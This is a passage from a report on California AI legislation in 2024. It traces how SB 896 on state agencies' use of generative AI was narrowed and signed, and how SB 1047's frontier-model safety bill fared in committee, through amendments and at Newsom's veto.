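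The committee also deleted some of the nonbinding findings: the line about encouraging the private sector, one about companies' responsibility to check GenAI services they buy from others, and one urging the Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on automated decisions.

### Final votes and the governor's signature

The Assembly passed the narrowed bill 76–0 on 26 August. The four members who hadn't voted in Appropriations all supported it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39–0 two days later, and the bill reached the governor on 4 September.

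When Newsom signed SB 896 on 29 September, he wrote that it "codifies several important aspects" of his order, and summarized it as a requirement to update reports the order had called for (Newsom, 2024). He didn't mention the disclosure rule, the main part of the law that didn't come from him.

Dodd's public description of the bill hardly changed as the bill shrank. In January he said it would help the state identify risks and "develop appropriate guidelines", a phrase he repeated in July in Government Technology's *Dodd’s GenAI Accountability Act Bill Clears Hurdle* (2024). In his office's release on the signing, published in the Carmichael Times as *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024), he praised it as a step toward "developing appropriate guidelines", six weeks after the duty to develop them was removed. In the same release, Brian Hofer, the executive director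 of Secure Justice, credited the law with addressing "procurement, use, and training". The law directs agencies to consider buying GenAI, but it mentions training only in its findings.

### How much did the cuts matter?

The cuts left SB 896 with little substance. Whether they also reduced public protection depends on how much the governor's order already covered, and the answer differs between the May and August cuts.

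Most of what the committee removed in August was already happening. The state had published its first guidelines on buying and using GenAI in March 2024. In May it announced agreements to pay five vendors $1 each to test GenAI tools. The guidelines on vulnerable communities and CDT's contract rules followed within a year. The Assembly Appropriations analyst had found that the July bill went significantly beyond the order in only two ways: the disclosure rule and the Privacy Protection Agency's role. The disclosure rule stayed in the bill. The agency would have helped write reports and guidelines, but the bill gave it no power to block a purchase, so its removal was probably a modest loss.

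The inventory might have been more useful than it appears. AB 302 already required an inventory of high-risk systems, but the first one listed none. A named senior manager in each agency would at least have given legislators someone to question about that result. But agencies would still have decided which of their own uses were high-risk, and they would have had to report only if CDT or the Government Operations Agency asked.

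The stronger objection to the August cuts is that an executive order is a poor substitute for a statute. The order applies to agencies under the governor's authority, while the bill covered "any state agency or department", which seems to include those run by separately elected officials such as the attorney general. A later governor can also withdraw the order, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. The July text would have required his successor to keep guidelines that addressed safety, discrimination, privacy and notice. The guidelines could have been weak, but dropping them altogether would have required a new law.

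The order concerned GenAI and did not require agencies to check older scoring systems before adopting them, so it did not replace the checks that the May amendment deleted. That deletion was therefore probably the most important cut. All six high-risk systems in use in the 2026 inventory are of the older kind. Even loosely worded checks would have legally required each agency's director to look at such a system before approving it.

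## What happened when SB 1047 came before Dodd's committee?

On 23 April 2024 the G.O. Committee approved SB 1047 by 11–0, with five members not voting, after Dodd recommended it. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to check them for catastrophic dangers and take precautions. Both houses later passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

### The bill in April 2024

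The bill covered any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any that developers could expect to perform similarly. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) includes the committee's analysis, which BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates to 19 April. The analyst gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models, but the bill might not have applied to any of them. Wiener's office estimated that training the largest models so far had taken about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and wanted testing to start with the next generation.

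Developers had to look for "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if someone could use it to cause any of the following harms, and if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
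- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

Before training began, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. If it could, it could certify that under penalty of perjury and claim a "limited duty exemption". Otherwise it had to protect the model against cyberattack, have a way to shut down every copy it controlled, and write and follow a safety protocol. It then had to test the trained model and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. If an unreasonable risk of one of these harms remained, it could not train or release the model.

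The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, and the bill protected employees who reported violations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version, which set the maximum penalty at 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that cost was $100 million, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

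Rules for private AI companies are a long way from the G.O. Committee's usual work. But three parts of the bill were about the state itself:

- The Frontier Model Division, a new office inside CDT, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, issued safety guidance, published anonymized reports of incidents and advised the attorney general on possible violations. It could charge developers fees.
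- CDT would have hired consultants to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. This part would take effect only if the Legislature funded it.
- The division would have appointed a committee to advise the governor on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency, and how to respond. The governor could already declare one over cyberterrorism, thanks to a law that Dodd wrote in 2017, SB 532.

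The analyst explained these parts but took no position on the bill. Much of the analysis, including a long passage on how to define AI, matches the Judiciary Committee's word for word. The two committees had worked out that definition with Wiener and others, and it seems to be the G.O. Committee's clearest contribution to the bill's text. The G.O. Committee did not amend the bill at the hearing.

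The analysis lists 43 supporters, many of them AI safety groups and startups, and 12 opponents, most of them business associations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are on neither list, though some of the opposing trade associations, including TechNet, represent large technology companies.

### The case for the bill

The hearing began without a quorum, and hardly anyone was there. "It is good to hang out with the two of you," Wiener told Dodd and Scott Wilk, the vice chair, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

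Wiener started with the changes he had made since the Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 2 April. They included stronger whistleblower procedures and clearer treatment of honest mistakes about the exemption. He had also deleted a provision on joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect all the damages from any one of several responsible parties. Wiener said existing law already provided for that. The analysis still lists a narrower version for affiliated companies that structured themselves to avoid liability, so he probably deleted only the general rule.

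He argued mainly that nobody else would act. Congress had failed to pass laws on social media and data privacy despite years of bipartisan support, and a president could revoke an executive order "in a heartbeat". President Trump did revoke President Biden's AI order in January 2025.

Dodd interrupted Wiener as he began to describe the startups that backed him, because Dodd had to present a bill to another committee. He left Wilk in charge. Wiener continued with the example of Imbue, a startup that supported SB 1047 even though, he said, it would be subject to it. He cited a new antibiotic as an example of AI's promise and a model that had generated tens of thousands of toxins in 2022 as an example of its dangers.

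Two of the bill's sponsors testified with him. Teri Olle, director of the advocacy group Economic Security California Action, talked about market power and barely mentioned safety. She said that a handful of companies controlled the computing capacity needed for advanced AI, and so decided who could build it. Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford's main AI research lab had 68. Olle wanted CalCompute to give academics and other researchers an alternative, and compared it to the state's earlier investment in stem cell research. She didn't say how large CalCompute would have to be to make a difference, and the bill set aside no money for it.

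Sunny Gandhi, of the youth group Encode Justice, argued for the bill on safety grounds, warning that advanced AI could help people design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. He said young people would bear the brunt of decisions made now, and compared inaction on AI to the government's record on climate change, gun violence and mental health.

### The objections

Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce, who was standing in for a colleague, was the main opposition witness. He said the Chamber shared Wiener's goal but had three main concerns:

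- Vague terms. Golombek said developers couldn't be sure what counted as a covered model, a hazardous capability or a "positive safety determination". CalChamber (2024) had made a similar complaint after the Judiciary vote, calling the requirements "confusing and infeasible".
- Liability. Developers would be responsible for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses" of a model, he said, even after a third party had jailbroken it, meaning got around its safeguards.
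- Federal action. He wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to finish its work on standards.

Dylan Hoffman of TechNet endorsed the Chamber's comments and said he looked forward to working on amendments.

The complaint about vagueness had some merit, since a developer would have had to predict before training whether a model might become dangerous. But one of Golombek's examples was out of date, because the amended bill had already replaced the "positive safety determination" with the limited duty exemption.

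He exaggerated the liability. The bill covered only disasters on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and it required only "reasonable" safeguards. But he was right that developers would have had to consider what other people did to their models. They could claim the exemption only after allowing for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. That was a serious problem for companies that release their models openly, because they can't take back copies that others have downloaded.

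Wiener responded to Golombek, though not point by point, when Senator Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, asked whether developers were taking security "to the next level". Wiener said that companies already did the kinds of testing the bill required, including red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and that he wanted all of them to do it. He added that he had chosen not to require a government license before release, although some people had urged him to. He said "we're not asking for perfection", but if testing showed that a model might shut down the power grid, the developer should take steps to prevent it.

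### Wilk, Dodd and the vote

Wilk changed his mind at the hearing. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all nine Democrats on the Judiciary Committee had voted for the bill, while Wilk and the other Republican had not voted. Wilk explained that he had abstained because much of the subject was "over our heads". He had since read about AI and concluded that somebody had to act if the federal government wouldn't. "I really would rather err on the side of safety than innovation," he said, because he thought the technology was potentially very dangerous.

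Dodd was back by this point. The transcript doesn't show when he returned, but it doesn't record him speaking between his departure and the end of Archuleta's questions, so he may have missed most of the testimony on both sides. He asked Wiener no questions. He joked that Wilk had made some people in the room happy, then briefly gave his own view, saying, "Obviously we've got to have guardrails." He thanked Wiener for the amendments and recommended an aye vote.

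These few sentences are the best evidence of what Dodd thought of SB 1047. They show that he would support safety duties for AI developers, though he had never proposed any himself. They leave unclear which of the bill's provisions he thought mattered and whether he found the evidence of catastrophic risk convincing.

The vote came later in the meeting, once enough senators had arrived. Archuleta made the motion, and the first roll call produced seven ayes, too few for a committee of 16. Dodd kept the vote open and returned to it near the end. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives the final count as 11 ayes, no noes and five members not voting. Calling this result unanimous would overstate the support, because abstentions make it harder for a bill to reach a majority. Still, no one voted against SB 1047, whereas Josh Becker's SB 942, on labeling AI-generated content, drew a no vote the same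 day.

### From the committee to the governor

Opposition grew as the bill advanced. The Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day.

The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *2023–24 Legislative Bill Summary* gives these totals without names, so it doesn't show how Dodd voted on the floor. He had recommended the bill a month before the first vote, so he was probably not the one senator who opposed it then. His position in August is less certain. He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the veto.

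In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the limited duty exemption and adding audits by outside firms from 2028. In August the Assembly moved the start of the audits up to 2026 and dropped the Frontier Model Division. Developers would send a statement of compliance to the attorney general, no longer under penalty of perjury. A new Board of Frontier Models would sit in the Government Operations Agency, independent of CDT. The agency would also oversee CalCompute, which was reduced to a consortium to plan a cluster. The changes thus eliminated one of the two projects that had given the G.O. Committee its strongest claim to the bill, the Frontier Model Division, and moved the other, CalCompute, out of CDT.

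### The veto

Newsom had three main objections to SB 1047. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a developer's system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it wasn't based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

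The industry coalition made the point about size in its letter to Dodd's committee, although Golombek hadn't raised it in person. One of Wiener's examples supports it. The model that generated the toxins in 2022 was a small drug discovery tool, trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But this is a reason to regulate dangerous small models too, and not obviously a reason to leave large ones unregulated. The final bill would also have let the Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model each year from 2027.

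Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes more sense for AI that helps decide who gets a loan or medical treatment. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary chatbot, so it is hard to judge that danger by the setting in which a company offers a model.

He rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which put him closer to Wiener than to the Chamber on the federal question.

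### Two bills in one announcement

Newsom announced his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 896 together. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) opens with three experts who would help the state develop guardrails for GenAI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. It then reports that Newsom had signed 17 GenAI bills in the previous 30 days, though the list at the end has 18.

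The announcement mentions SB 896 just before the veto and introduces it as a law on threats to critical infrastructure, including ones that could cause mass casualties. The disclosure rule appears only in the list. Dodd's law put no duties on a company about to release a dangerous model, so it was not a partial substitute for Wiener's bill, but this presentation made it look like one.

The final text of Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have put most of its rules in the Business and Professions Code. It differed from SB 896 in these main ways:

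| | SB 896 (signed) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | State agencies | Developers of covered models, and operators of large computing clusters |
| Main duties | Disclose GenAI messages, consider GenAI's uses, study its threats | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor, report incidents |
| Limit on dangerous systems | None | No release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
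| Enforcement | No penalties | Lawsuits by the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | None | For developers' employees and contractors |
| New state bodies | None | Board of Frontier Models, and a consortium to plan CalCompute |

California regulated frontier developers a year later with SB 53, after Dodd had left the Senate. Wiener wrote that law too, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 does not require outside audits, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.
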